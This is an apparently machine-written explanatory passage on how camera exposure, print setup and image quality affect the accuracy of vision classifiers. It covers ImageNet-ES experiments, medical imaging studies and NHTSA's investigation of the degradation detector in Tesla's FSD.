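where $L$ is the light coming from the patch, $t$ the exposure time, $S$ the ISO and $A$ the f-number. Auto exposure is the camera's own choice of these settings. The camera measures the light coming from the scene, which photographers call metering, and aims for a photograph that looks well exposed to people.

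Too much light saturates parts of the sensor, which then record everything above their limit as the same white. Too little light obscures differences in brightness because the number of photons reaching the sensor varies randomly by about its square root. Suppose two neighbouring patches send 10,000 and 12,000 photons to the sensor. Each count varies by about 100, so the difference is obvious. With a thousandth of the light, the counts are 10 and 12 and each varies by about 3, so the darker patch will often appear brighter. Multiplying both counts by 1,000 in software also multiplies the random variation. Darkening a finished photograph, as the computed corruptions do, is milder because it reduces the signal and noise together and loses only the detail removed by rounding.

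### Photographs of a screen and photographs of prints

Baek, Park and colleagues built ImageNet-ES by showing ImageNet photographs from 200 classes on a television. In *ImageNet-ES-Diverse*, a second collection from the same group, the camera photographed prints instead, because a screen gives off its own light and most objects don't. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, introduced it. The two test sets compare as follows:

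| | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the camera | 1,000 photographs on a 55-inch screen | the same 1,000, printed on A4 plastic banners |
| Lighting | two lamps, on or off | two lamps, six combinations of strength and direction |
| Shots per photograph and lighting | 5 with auto exposure, 27 manual | 5 with auto exposure, 27 manual |
| Test images | 64,000 | 192,000 |

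The 27 manual settings combine three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). By the formula above, the brightest combination records the same scene about 164,000 times as brightly as the darkest. Many of the manual shots must therefore be almost black or almost white, whatever the lamp setting.

Baek, Han and colleagues tested 12 model configurations, from a ResNet-50 to a version of DINOv2 with 1.1 billion parameters. Their average accuracies were:

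| Images | ImageNet-ES (%) | ImageNet-ES-Diverse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original digital photographs | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Auto exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Average of the 27 manual settings | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| Best single manual setting for everything | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Setting chosen by Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best setting for each photograph and model | 95.4 | 77.3 |

Lens is the paper's method for choosing a setting. The last row shows an "oracle", which picks the setting after checking whether the classifier's answer is right.

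On the screen, auto exposure did surprisingly worse than the average manual setting, even though the manual settings include extreme ones. The lamps were not the main cause. Switching them off changed accuracy under auto exposure by only 2 to 4 percentage points in the models that Baek and colleagues compared in 2024, presumably because the screen supplied most of the light.

The 2024 experiments also tested whether training on digitally altered images prepares a network for real exposure errors. Adding two strong kinds of digital alteration to a ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the ordinary training images with photographs of the screen raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%. Unfamiliarity with such images therefore explains part of the loss, as it did for low contrast,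 but retraining recovered much less here. The gain might be smaller elsewhere, because the new training images came from the same room, screen and camera as the test images.

### Choosing a setting by the classifier's confidence

Lens works in three steps:

1. The camera photographs the scene with each candidate setting.
2. The classifier labels every shot, and the software records its confidence.
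3. The software keeps the shot with the highest confidence and uses its label.

This method needs no correct labels and no training. Taking all 27 shots requires 2.41 seconds. For EfficientNet-B0, a small network, limiting the choice to the 18 fastest settings cuts this to 0.16 seconds. The limit did not lower accuracy on the screen (78.6%, compared with 77.8% for all 27), but it lowered accuracy on the prints from 39.6% to 31.4%, probably because prints need longer exposures.

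Confidence is used here only to rank shots of the same picture, which is an easier task than in the tests on ordinary photographs. But picking the shot with the highest of 27 confidence values also favours shots on which the classifier is confident and wrong. Baek and colleagues suggest that such overconfidence accounts for part of the gap between Lens and the oracle.

Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), from the same group, later tried a different criterion in *Measurement Plasticity*. They kept the five shots whose features in CLIP's early layers were statistically closest to those of ordinary ImageNet photographs, then took a vote among the most confident crops of those shots. This raised accuracy from 64.7% with Lens to 67.3% on the prints, and from 84.4% to 87.9% on the screen. When they compared features from the last layer instead, accuracy on the prints fell to 20%. The simple patterns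 in early layers can therefore help identify usable shots, at least when the picture stays the same and the comparison is with familiar images.

Baek and colleagues conclude from Lens's success that the settings that suit a network differ from those that look good to people. Under three of the six lighting conditions, Lens tended to pick shots so dark or so bright that people may struggle to see the details. A ResNet-50 still labelled 64% to 67% of the chosen shots correctly, compared with 20% to 49% of shots taken with auto exposure or a setting that looked good to people.

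This evidence is limited because it rests on examples rather than ratings from a panel of viewers. The accuracy table also suggests a simpler explanation for the prints, which is that most of the gain came from avoiding whatever auto exposure did to them, and that adjusting the camera for each picture added little. One manual setting, used for every print under every lighting, gave 58.3% accuracy, within two points of Lens and 24 points above auto exposure.

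The screen results support the same conclusion if the fixed setting can differ between models. The 2024 paper reports each model's accuracy at its best manual setting. For all 11 configurations that appear in both papers, this is 1 to 4 points higher than the accuracy with Lens. The comparison favours the 2024 figures, because the researchers used the test results to identify the best setting, while Lens did not use labels.

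### Twenty prints photographed again

If auto exposure did badly because of how the prints were set up, it should do better with a different setup. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, using 20 photographs drawn at random from the 1,000. They reprinted these and photographed the prints under a studio light at five strengths, with three auto exposure shots and the same 27 manual settings at each strength. They then ran the same 12 model configurations on the new photographs.

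The published description of ImageNet-ES-Diverse doesn't fully specify how large the pictures were on the page, so Yuan and colleagues used two print sizes. In the small prints, each pixel of the original file is 1/600 of an inch wide, which makes a typical photograph about 2 cm wide. The large prints are 13 cm wide. The researchers photographed both sizes twice, once in a wide view of the whole page and once with the lens zoomed in. The small print in the wide view was their closest imitation of the original benchmark.

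The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The second column shows how much of the camera's frame the classifier received, calculated from the crop sizes of one typical photograph.

| Procedure | Share of frame (%) | Auto exposure | Lens | Best single setting | Best setting per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark, same 20 photographs | 0.2 | 28.4 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 74.6 |
| Small print, wide view | 0.3 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
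| Small print, zoomed in | 1.9 | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print, wide view | 10 | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 70 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.8 |

On the released images, Lens beat auto exposure by about 20 points and was ahead for all 12 configurations. In the new captures, it trailed by 0.6 to 1.6 points, though it was still ahead in 17 of the 48 combinations of model and procedure, including all four for EfficientNet-B0.

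Auto exposure came within about 1.3 points of the best single setting in all four new procedures, but fell 23 points short of it on the released images. Lens roughly matched the best single setting on the released images too, so its large lead over auto exposure there reflects how badly auto exposure did.

### Print size, zoom and metering

Print size affected accuracy much more than zoom did. In the wide view, larger prints raised accuracy under auto exposure from 53.9% to 86.3%. Zooming in added 7 percentage points for small prints and about 1 for large ones.

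Most of this must come from detail missing in the prints rather than a shortage of camera pixels. Zoomed-in crops of the small prints were about 840 pixels wide, more than most classifiers use, but accuracy was still 25 points lower than for large prints in the wide view. Printers build up colours from dots of a few inks and can't reproduce 600 differently coloured pixels per inch. Yuan and colleagues saw less fine detail and more printing artefacts in the small prints. If the original banners had the same problem, part of the accuracy lost on ImageNet-ES-Diverse is unrelated to light or exposure.

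Auto exposure did much worse than Lens on the released images. Both used the same prints, so print size doesn't explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues noticed that the auto exposure shots in the benchmark often look dark. They suggest the camera metered the whole frame, including a large white area, while the classifier received only the small crop in the middle.

The effect is easy to calculate for a simple camera that scales every scene to an average reflectance of 18%, a mid-tone. Suppose the white page reflects 80% of the light and the printed photograph 20%. If the print covers almost none of the frame, the camera multiplies everything by 18/80, and the photograph comes out at 4.5%, less than a quarter of its true reflectance. If the print covers 70% of the frame, the average is 38% and the photograph comes out at 9.5%. Real cameras meter several areas and weight them more elaborately,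 so the errors may be smaller.

If auto exposure holds the uncropped frame near the same middle brightness while the object goes dark, the brightness of the frame would be useless for predicting errors. Only the brightness of the crop would show that the object is dark.

But metering can't be the whole explanation, because auto exposure was 53.9% accurate in the wide view, where the small print also covered a tiny part of a white page. Perhaps the Canon camera used for the benchmark meters differently from the Sony in the new study. Yuan and colleagues also list printing quality, focus, lighting and the cameras' image processing as possible causes, and say they can't separate these causes without the original uncropped shots and exposure records. It is easier to check whether dark crops account for most of the errors, because anyone can compute the mean grey value of the released crops.

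### How far the new results go

With 20 photographs, each one counts for 5 percentage points of a model's accuracy in a given procedure. Auto exposure's small lead over Lens is therefore no evidence that auto exposure is better. The 20 photographs also seem harder than average, since Lens was 49.0% accurate on them and 59.8% on the full benchmark.

The evidence that Lens's 20-point lead disappeared is much stronger. An unlucky choice of photographs can't explain the change, because Lens leads on the released images of the same 20 photographs and by even more, about 26 points, on all 1,000. But the camera, lens, printer, paper and lamps all changed at once, so the comparison shows that the setup matters but not which part of it. The new study also kept its lamp in one place, while the benchmark varied the direction of the light, so Lens might still help in lighting that a camera's meter misreads.

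Yuan and colleagues see the oracle's lead over auto exposure, 8 to 25 points in the new captures, as a sign that better camera control could still help. The lead is an upper limit on the possible gain, and no real system is likely to reach it, because the oracle counts a photograph as correct if any of its 27 shots gets the right label. If five shots are usable and the classifier labels each one "wolf" or "husky" at random, at least one label will be right 97% of the time, even though no setting is better than the others.

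To avoid prints altogether, they also photographed four scale models: a dog, two cars and a frog. With three lightings and 288 manual settings, auto exposure was 62.5% accurate and Lens 51.4%. Auto exposure did better for eight configurations, Lens did better for two, and they tied for two. The 11-point gap amounts to 16 of 144 answers, all about the same four objects, so it is weak evidence about objects in general. The longer list of settings may also have hurt Lens by making it more likely to pick a confident mistake.

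The benchmark's creators don't appear to have published a reply. Im and colleagues' paper uses both of their benchmarks but came out before the new study, and the paper's comparison of methods on the prints has the same weakness. Seven ways of adapting CLIP after the shot reached at most 41.7% with auto exposure, compared with 61.1% for unadapted CLIP with Lens. Im and colleagues take this as evidence that software can't recover what the sensor missed. Software can't recover lost photons, but the size of the gap depends on how badly this camera exposed these prints.

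### Traces of the camera in a network's features

Camera settings might also affect a classifier without visibly damaging the photograph. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. They trained a linear classifier to predict the camera settings from these numbers, using Flickr photographs whose files record the settings. They covered the central 95% of each image so that the classifier couldn't rely on its content, such as a night scene, where high ISO is common.

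The encoders' features still predicted ISO, aperture and exposure time well above chance. They also contained information about the camera's manufacturer. Guessing among nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time, but predictions from every encoder trained on images and text, as CLIP is, were right more than 20% of the time, and those from some were right more than 30%. The features also predicted the settings for ImageNet-ES images, which is less surprising because the exposures in that dataset differ so much.

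A trace in the features doesn't necessarily change the predicted label. Ramos and colleagues tested whether it does for processing done after the shot, such as JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. Their classifier gave each photograph the most common label among its nearest neighbours, the training images with the most similar features. Accuracy fell considerably for some encoders when training images of the correct class had different compression from the test image and those of all other classes had the same compression as the test image. The reverse arrangement could raise accuracy. These are extreme cases. When compression was assigned at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal.

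To test the effect of the camera, the researchers used image search instead of classification. They built a dataset, *PairCams*, by photographing 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder then had to find the matching photograph from the other type of camera. Some encoders found almost every match when the wrong answers also came from that other type, but fewer than 85% when the wrong answers came from the same type as the query. The camera can therefore change which photographs a network treats as similar. The researchers used *PairCams* only for search, so whether the camera changes the predicted class remains untested. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a follow-up that scores processing and camera traces separately, also uses class labels for processing and image search for cameras.

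## Medical images and the difficulty of the patient's case

The experiments with prints changed the light but kept the picture the same. In a clinic, the patients also differ, so a model can miss a disease either because the photograph is bad or because the disease barely shows. An overall error rate doesn't separate these causes. Two older studies, from 2020 and 2021, each examined one of them.

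### Scoring redness in darkened photographs

Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Automated severity scoring of atopic dermatitis patients by a deep neural network*, trained networks to grade eczema. Doctors score redness, bumps, scratch marks and thickened skin from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The researchers cropped patches of affected skin from hospital photographs, left out blurred and poor ones, and collected 500 patches for each score of each sign. They then darkened and brightened the patches in steps of 20%. A ResNet with 101 layers scored redness with these accuracies:

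| Change in brightness | Darkened (%) | Brightened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| 20% | 89.0 | 86.6 |
| 40% | 68.5 | 62.0 |
| 60% | 42.0 | 42.6 |
| 80% | 27.5 | 31.8 |

The network's accuracy on the darkest patches was close to chance, which is about 25% for four equally common scores.

Colour is direct evidence for the score here, and changing the brightness changes how much redder one patch looks than another. Suppose mildly red skin has red, green and blue values of 200, 160 and 140, and severely red skin has 200, 100 and 90. Red exceeds green by 40 in the first patch and by 100 in the second. If darkening by 60% means multiplying every value by 0.4, the severe patch becomes 80, 40 and 36, and its red exceeds its green by only 40, the same as in the mild patch before darkening. A network that measured redness by this difference would give the darkened severe patch too low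 a score.

The ratio of red to green is still 2.0 in the darkened patch, so darkening preserves the evidence. Brightening by 60% does more damage because it lowers the ratio to 1.6. The red value would rise to 320 but is clipped at 255, while green rises to 160. When Bang and colleagues trained the network on patches at all nine brightness levels, its accuracy rose above 86%, so most of the lost accuracy was due to unfamiliar brightness.

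Redness can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell similarly for the other three signs. Some of those signs depend on brightness for another reason. Thickened skin, for example, shows up in photographs partly through the shadows in its wrinkles.

In a collection that is half original patches and half patches darkened by 80%, brightness level would predict the first network's errors with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 if the darkening were 20%. Real collections probably contain few photographs this badly exposed. In *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis* (2026), only 6 of 71 photographs patients took of their own skin were rated bad for lighting, resolution, clarity and focus together.

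The high accuracy on unaltered patches may be inflated. Bang and colleagues used 5,600 patches for training and 2,400 for testing, but they don't say whether they kept each patient's patches in only one of these sets. If they didn't, the network may have recognised particular patients' skin. On photographs from a second hospital, accuracy was 86% to 91%, which is 4 to 11 percentage points below the best results at the first. The researchers attribute this to differences between the doctors who scored the images, but having the same patients in the training and test sets would produce the same gap.

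The second hospital's results also don't fit the stated 400 images per sign. With 400 images, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.25, but 90.63% is not. All four percentages fit 64 images or a multiple of 64.

### Eleven errors on photographs of the retina

Glaucoma gradually destroys the optic nerve. In a photograph of the retina, the nerve appears as a disc with a pale hollow, the cup, which usually widens as the disease advances. A visual field value closer to zero means milder disease. In *Deep learning assisted detection of glaucomatous optic neuropathy*, Ko, Wey and colleagues (2020) tested a network on 181 retinal photographs and compared the eyes it classified correctly with those it misclassified.

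| | Eyes | Mean cup-to-disc ratio | Mean visual field deviation (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, detected | 87 | 0.80 | −6.49 |
| Glaucoma, missed | 7 | 0.67 | −2.16 |
| Healthy, recognised | 83 | 0.41 | – |
| Healthy, wrongly flagged | 4 | 0.57 | – |

The network missed patients with milder disease and flagged healthy people whose eyes looked somewhat like diseased ones. The error counts match the published rates for a version retrained with 50 extra photographs from a public collection, whereas the original network's rates would give 4 missed eyes and 5 false alarms.

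Ko and colleagues had only seven misses and four false alarms to analyse, which can't establish much. They made nine comparisons, and the four that reached significance had p-values between 0.011 and 0.037. None would remain significant after a simple correction for nine tests, which requires a p-value below 0.006. All seven missed eyes had mild disease, but if 60% of the glaucomatous eyes were mild, seven random misses would all be mild about 3% of the time. The network missed none of the roughly 38 more advanced cases, but its true miss rate for such cases could still be nearly 8%.

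The pattern is plausible, though, because a much larger study found something similar. The review *Lights and Shadows on Artificial Intelligence in Glaucoma* (2025) describes a network developed and tested with 48,116 photographs. The network's false alarms came mainly from eyes with naturally large optic cups or damage from severe short-sightedness, and its misses were generally in very short-sighted eyes.

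None of this tests exposure, because Ko and colleagues included only photographs with a clear view of the disc, and their software evened out brightness and sharpened the images first. When they skipped this preparation, the AUC for detecting glaucoma rose from 0.984 to 0.993 on their own hospital's photographs and fell from 0.937 to 0.897 on the public ones. With only 51 public test photographs, the margins of error overlap widely.

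The source of the photographs mattered far more. Before the retraining, the network was 33.3% accurate on the public photographs and classified about 34 of the 38 glaucomatous eyes as healthy. Adding the 50 photographs raised accuracy to 80.3%. The public collection may differ in cameras, lighting or patients, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### Hidden evidence and faint evidence

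A blurred photograph can hide signs of advanced glaucoma, so taking it again may help. Early glaucoma may be hard to see even in a sharp photograph because the damage is slight, so the patient needs another kind of test or a later check-up.

Poor image quality can also affect difficult cases more than easy ones. Suppose an advanced lesion differs from the surrounding tissue by 40 grey levels and an early one by 8, and both stand out against noise of about 5 levels. If haze halves the contrast but leaves the noise unchanged, the differences shrink to 20 and 4, and only the early lesion disappears into the noise. Poor image quality may therefore contribute to a model's errors even when the model misses only mild cases.

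The patient's own body, as well as poor photography, can hide an abnormality in an image. *Development and evaluation of a deep learning system* (2025) covers wide-angle photographs of the retina, and most of the abnormalities its system missed were hidden by imaging artefacts or by clouding inside the eye. Better exposure wouldn't remove the clouding. Adding a program that removes artefacts greatly reduced the number of missed abnormalities, and the few still missed were mainly too small or subtle for the system to find.

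To tell the two causes apart, a study must measure both on the same errors. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have done this, at least in part.

### Skin conditions that dermatologists disagree about

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google model on 2,250 patients' cases from clinics around San Francisco. The model receives up to six photographs and answers to 25 medical questions, then ranks 419 possible conditions. Its ranking counts as correct if the reference diagnosis is in the top three. The researchers measured how ambiguous each case was by how many of three dermatologists agreed on the diagnosis.

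| Agreement among dermatologists | Clinicians' photographs: accuracy (%) | Patients' photographs: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 82 | 72 |
| Two of three | 75 | 76 |
| None | 63 | 62 |

A regression included ambiguity, several measures of image quality, the type of condition, its place on the body and the patient's age, sex and skin type. Ambiguity was clearly associated with errors. The only quality measure clearly associated with errors was the presence of large areas of clothing or background, which depends on framing rather than exposure.

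This probably understates the harm done by bad photographs. The dermatologists judged the same photographs as the model, so a poor photograph could make them disagree with one another. Holding their agreement constant then removes part of the effect of image quality, just as holding a bird's contrast constant removes part of the effect of dim light. The researchers had also excluded a few cases that were impossible to diagnose, some because of poor images. In addition, a patient's other photographs can make up for one bad one.

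Ambiguity is clearly associated with errors but is a weak predictor of individual ones. Its AUC, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.61 for clinicians' photographs and 0.54 for patients'. Measuring it also takes three dermatologists. The mix of conditions affected average accuracy more than ambiguity did. When Rikhye and colleagues resampled the cases to match the conditions in the model's training data, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 83.6% on clinicians' photographs and from 70.7% to 79.1% on patients'.

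In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on magnified photographs of skin lesions and found 823 images that all five misclassified. If each network's errors had been spread at random, all five would have misclassified about three of the same images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the 823 images and 80 that all five networks had classified correctly.

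The dermatologists also struggled with the difficult images. Their diagnoses matched the label for 29.6% of them and 66.2% of the others. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08 for the difficult images and 0.61 for the others. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain this, at least in the part of the collection the researchers could check, because 245 of the 254 difficult images in that part had a diagnosis confirmed by examining tissue.

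Cino and colleagues call image quality "a primary driver" of these failures in their abstract, but write in their conclusion that quality "partially explained" them. The evidence fits the second claim better. Dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as too poor to diagnose. Even if all 18 were in the difficult group, they would make up less than a tenth of it. The researchers also removed the flagged images from that group before calculating the kappa of 0.08. Milder flaws may have remained, and nobody measured brightness or contrast.

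They combined several blur measures into one score. A cut-off that caught 15 of the 18 flagged images would also discard 37% of the good ones, which is too many even for detecting blur, the score's intended purpose.

### Measuring a collapsed lung with a second scan

*Pneumothorax* is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and it is hard to see on an X-ray when the patient is lying down. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) tested a commercial program on chest X-rays of patients who also had a CT scan, usually within a few hours. The CT scan showed the size of the air pocket even when the X-ray was poor, so researchers did not have to judge the difficulty of the case from the X-ray itself.

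The program detected 76 of 114 air pockets. The median size, measured at the widest point, was 35 mm for those it detected and 13 mm for those it missed. After adjustment for repeated scans of the same patients, it detected 97% of the pockets larger than 35 mm and 45% of the smaller ones.

Image quality also mattered. The researchers assessed it by recording whether the patient's body was rotated relative to the X-ray beam. In a regression that also included the size of the air pocket at the top and bottom of the lung, rotation multiplied the odds of detection by 0.16. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.04 to 0.68, because only 15 of the 114 cases were rotated. Each extra 10 mm of air at the top of the lung multiplied the odds by 4.3.

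Rotation has the larger effect when it occurs, but it explains few of the errors. Eight of the 38 missed pockets were on rotated X-rays, compared with 7 of the 76 detected ones. This gives rotation an AUC of 0.56, compared with about 0.73 for whether the pocket was larger than 35 mm. However, a program could check for rotation before anyone knows the diagnosis, while the size of the pocket is part of what the X-ray is meant to reveal. Neither measurement is a global image property, and the researchers judged rotation from the positions of the spine and collarbones.

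### Retinal screening and unreliable labels

*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) gives firmer evidence than the glaucoma study that mild disease is easier to miss. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels. Among 1,051 patients, the software missed 75 of 160 mild cases and none of the 25 moderate ones, and there were no severe cases. If it had missed moderate cases as often as mild ones, the chance of it catching all 25 would be less than one in a million.

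Yet severity would predict the individual misses with an AUC of only 0.61. Every missed patient had mild disease, but so did 85 of the 110 patients whose disease the software detected. Something else must separate the mild cases it found from those it missed, perhaps image quality, the position of the damage or differences in severity within the mild grade.

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) reviewed 180 screenings that a family doctor had referred to a specialist service but the software had not. At the second reading, 150 showed no apparent retinopathy, so the software was right not to refer them. Twelve showed mild disease, two moderate and one severe, but an ophthalmologist who reviewed the severe case found no signs of disease in the images. The paper also lists 29 images as impossible to grade,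 which brings the total to 194 instead of 180, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.

Many of the software's apparent false alarms were also correct. An ophthalmologist upheld 306 of 328 referrals that the software had proposed and family doctors had rejected. The researchers had chosen cases that the doctors had graded as mild, so the share upheld may be lower among the other rejected referrals. A test of whether brightness predicts the software's errors would have counted many of the doctors' mistakes as the software's if it had used the doctors' labels as the correct answers.

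### When a network relies on average colour

In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Kwark and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a global average helps to explain which patients a network misses. They trained ResNet-50s to detect prostate cancer in small tiles of tissue. One set of networks was trained on ordinary colour images of stained tissue, and the other on infrared images of the same tissue with ten channels instead of three. The infrared images contain more chemical information, but the networks trained on them were less accurate (76.4%, compared with 83.9%).

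The researchers then reduced each tile to its average colour, or average infrared spectrum, and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on stained tissue but by less than 0.5% on infrared images, so the infrared networks had evidently been using little more than the average. They were also much worse than the stained-tissue networks at detecting tumours that filled only a small part of a tile. A tumour covering 5% of a tile shifts the average by only 5% of the difference between tumour and healthy tissue, so a network that relies on the average has almost no evidence of the tumour, even in a clear image.

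## Detecting poor visibility in Tesla's driving system

A car has to act on whatever its cameras record, whereas a clinic can repeat a bad photograph or send the patient for another test. If the cameras no longer show enough of the road, a degradation detector should register this and warn the driver early enough to take over. Like ALERT, it has to predict another system's failures.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating the degradation detector in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system since 2024. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It has to find vehicles and pedestrians and plan a path around them, so its failures resemble an object detector's misses more than a classifier's wrong labels.

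### How early the warning has to come

Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$ when its cameras stop giving a usable view. If the alert comes after a delay $t_d$, the driver reacts after a further $t_r$, and the car then brakes at a rate $a$, it stops after

$$d = v\,(t_d+t_r)+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a driver's reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 150 metres to stop even if the alert is immediate. Each second of delay adds another 30 metres. AUC does not account for this delay, because a flagged foggy frame counts the same whether or not the driver still has time to brake.

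In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, the agency requested four separate times:

- from an obscurity coming into view to the system recognising it
- from recognition to the decision to keep driving or disengage
- from first detection to any alert
- from the alert to disengagement

### Nine crashes

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions with FSD engaged. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. FSD allegedly did not react appropriately to the reduced visibility. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

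On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, which it estimates covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The summary that closed the first stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, including the one that killed the pedestrian. It also defines the alleged defect more narrowly: the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

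NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD had not detected common conditions that impaired its view, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency also planned to examine six recent incidents that may be related, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving gets latest bit of scrutiny from NHTSA* (2026).

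Nine crashes are enough to justify an investigation, but not to calculate a failure rate. Nobody has published how often FSD warned drivers in time in fog or glare, or how often people crash in the same conditions without it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

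### Tesla's account

Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced the degradation detection system as part of that change. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the case for dropping radar made by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. He said that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, and that people also drive with eyes and a neural network. But people also see poorly in fog. An attentive driver usually notices this and slows down, and the degradation detector is supposed to detect the poor visibility for FSD.

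Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports a stronger claim, that those three crashes would not have occurred. NHTSA's concerns, as quoted by Teslarati, cover both the original detector and the updated version.

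Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claims eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this means that the network receives the sensor's raw readings, the network could distinguish bright areas that the camera's processing would have turned the same white. It still could not distinguish areas bright enough to saturate the sensor, or detect a car through thick fog. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which vehicles.

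In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla whether some of the company's public statements were accurate, including a post saying "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". On its website, Tesla does tell drivers that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter. No answer appears to be public, but Tesla may have sent one, since companies can ask the agency to keep their answers confidential. An October timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the investigation, with no recall or closure. In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD, and Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) repeats the company's claim that this version handles speed better in bad weather. Better speed handling could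 prevent crashes, but it isn't evidence that the car warns its driver sooner.

### Fog, glare and a dark road

NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, and that stop the driving system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. In a footnote, the agency adds that headlights may clear darkness, wipers may clear general rain, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. Darkness or glare therefore counts as reduced visibility only if it still prevents proper classification after the vehicle has turned on its headlights or adjusted the exposure.

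A detector based on mean brightness would fit this definition badly. Fog scatters light from an object out of the camera's view and adds scattered daylight. In the standard model, a pixel showing something at distance $D$ changes from $x$ to

$$x' = t\,x+(1-t)\,A,\qquad t=e^{-\beta D}$$

where $A$ is the grey value of the fog itself and $\beta$ measures its density. If $A$ equals the frame's mean and $t$ is the same everywhere, this is the same operation as ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. On a real road, $t$ falls with distance. Take a fog that leaves 5% of the contrast at 150 metres, and a car that differs from the road behind it by 50 grey levels in clear air. The difference is about 30 levels at 25 metres, 18 at 50 metres and 7 at 100 metres. At 150 metres, where the driver in the earlier example would have to be warned, it is 2.5.

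Glare can do its damage in a small part of the frame. The table compares the two with a clear day and a dark road, using invented frames:

| Frame | Brightness | RMS contrast | Difference between the car ahead and the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Night, headlights on | 28 | 40 | 50 |
| Fog, car at 150 metres | 100 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Glare covering the car | 106 | 50 | 0 |

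In the night frame, four fifths of the pixels are nearly black and the rest look as they do by day. In the fog frame, half the pixels show things 25 metres away and the other half things 150 metres away, and the fog has a grey value of 100. In the glare frame, the sun has turned 4% of the pixels white, including all of the car's.

A brightness threshold would flag only the night frame, where the car ahead is still clearly visible, and miss the fog and glare frames, where it is not. A contrast threshold would catch the fog but miss the glare. The glare frame has more contrast than the clear one because its white patch increases the spread of grey values while hiding what was there. Counting white pixels would catch this glare, but it would also flag a white lorry or fresh snow.

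Unlike the bluebird detectors, a car's software has a rough location for the region that matters, so it could measure contrast in the part of the frame where the road ahead should be. Low contrast there would not prove that visibility is poor, because an empty, freshly surfaced road has little contrast even on a clear day. The software still has to distinguish an empty road from one where it could not have detected anything.

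### What is known about Tesla's detector

Tesla has not disclosed which inputs its detector uses. They might include brightness, contrast, the driving network's internal features or none of these. The crashes show the harm that can result when a detector misses poor visibility, but they are not evidence that any particular image statistic failed.

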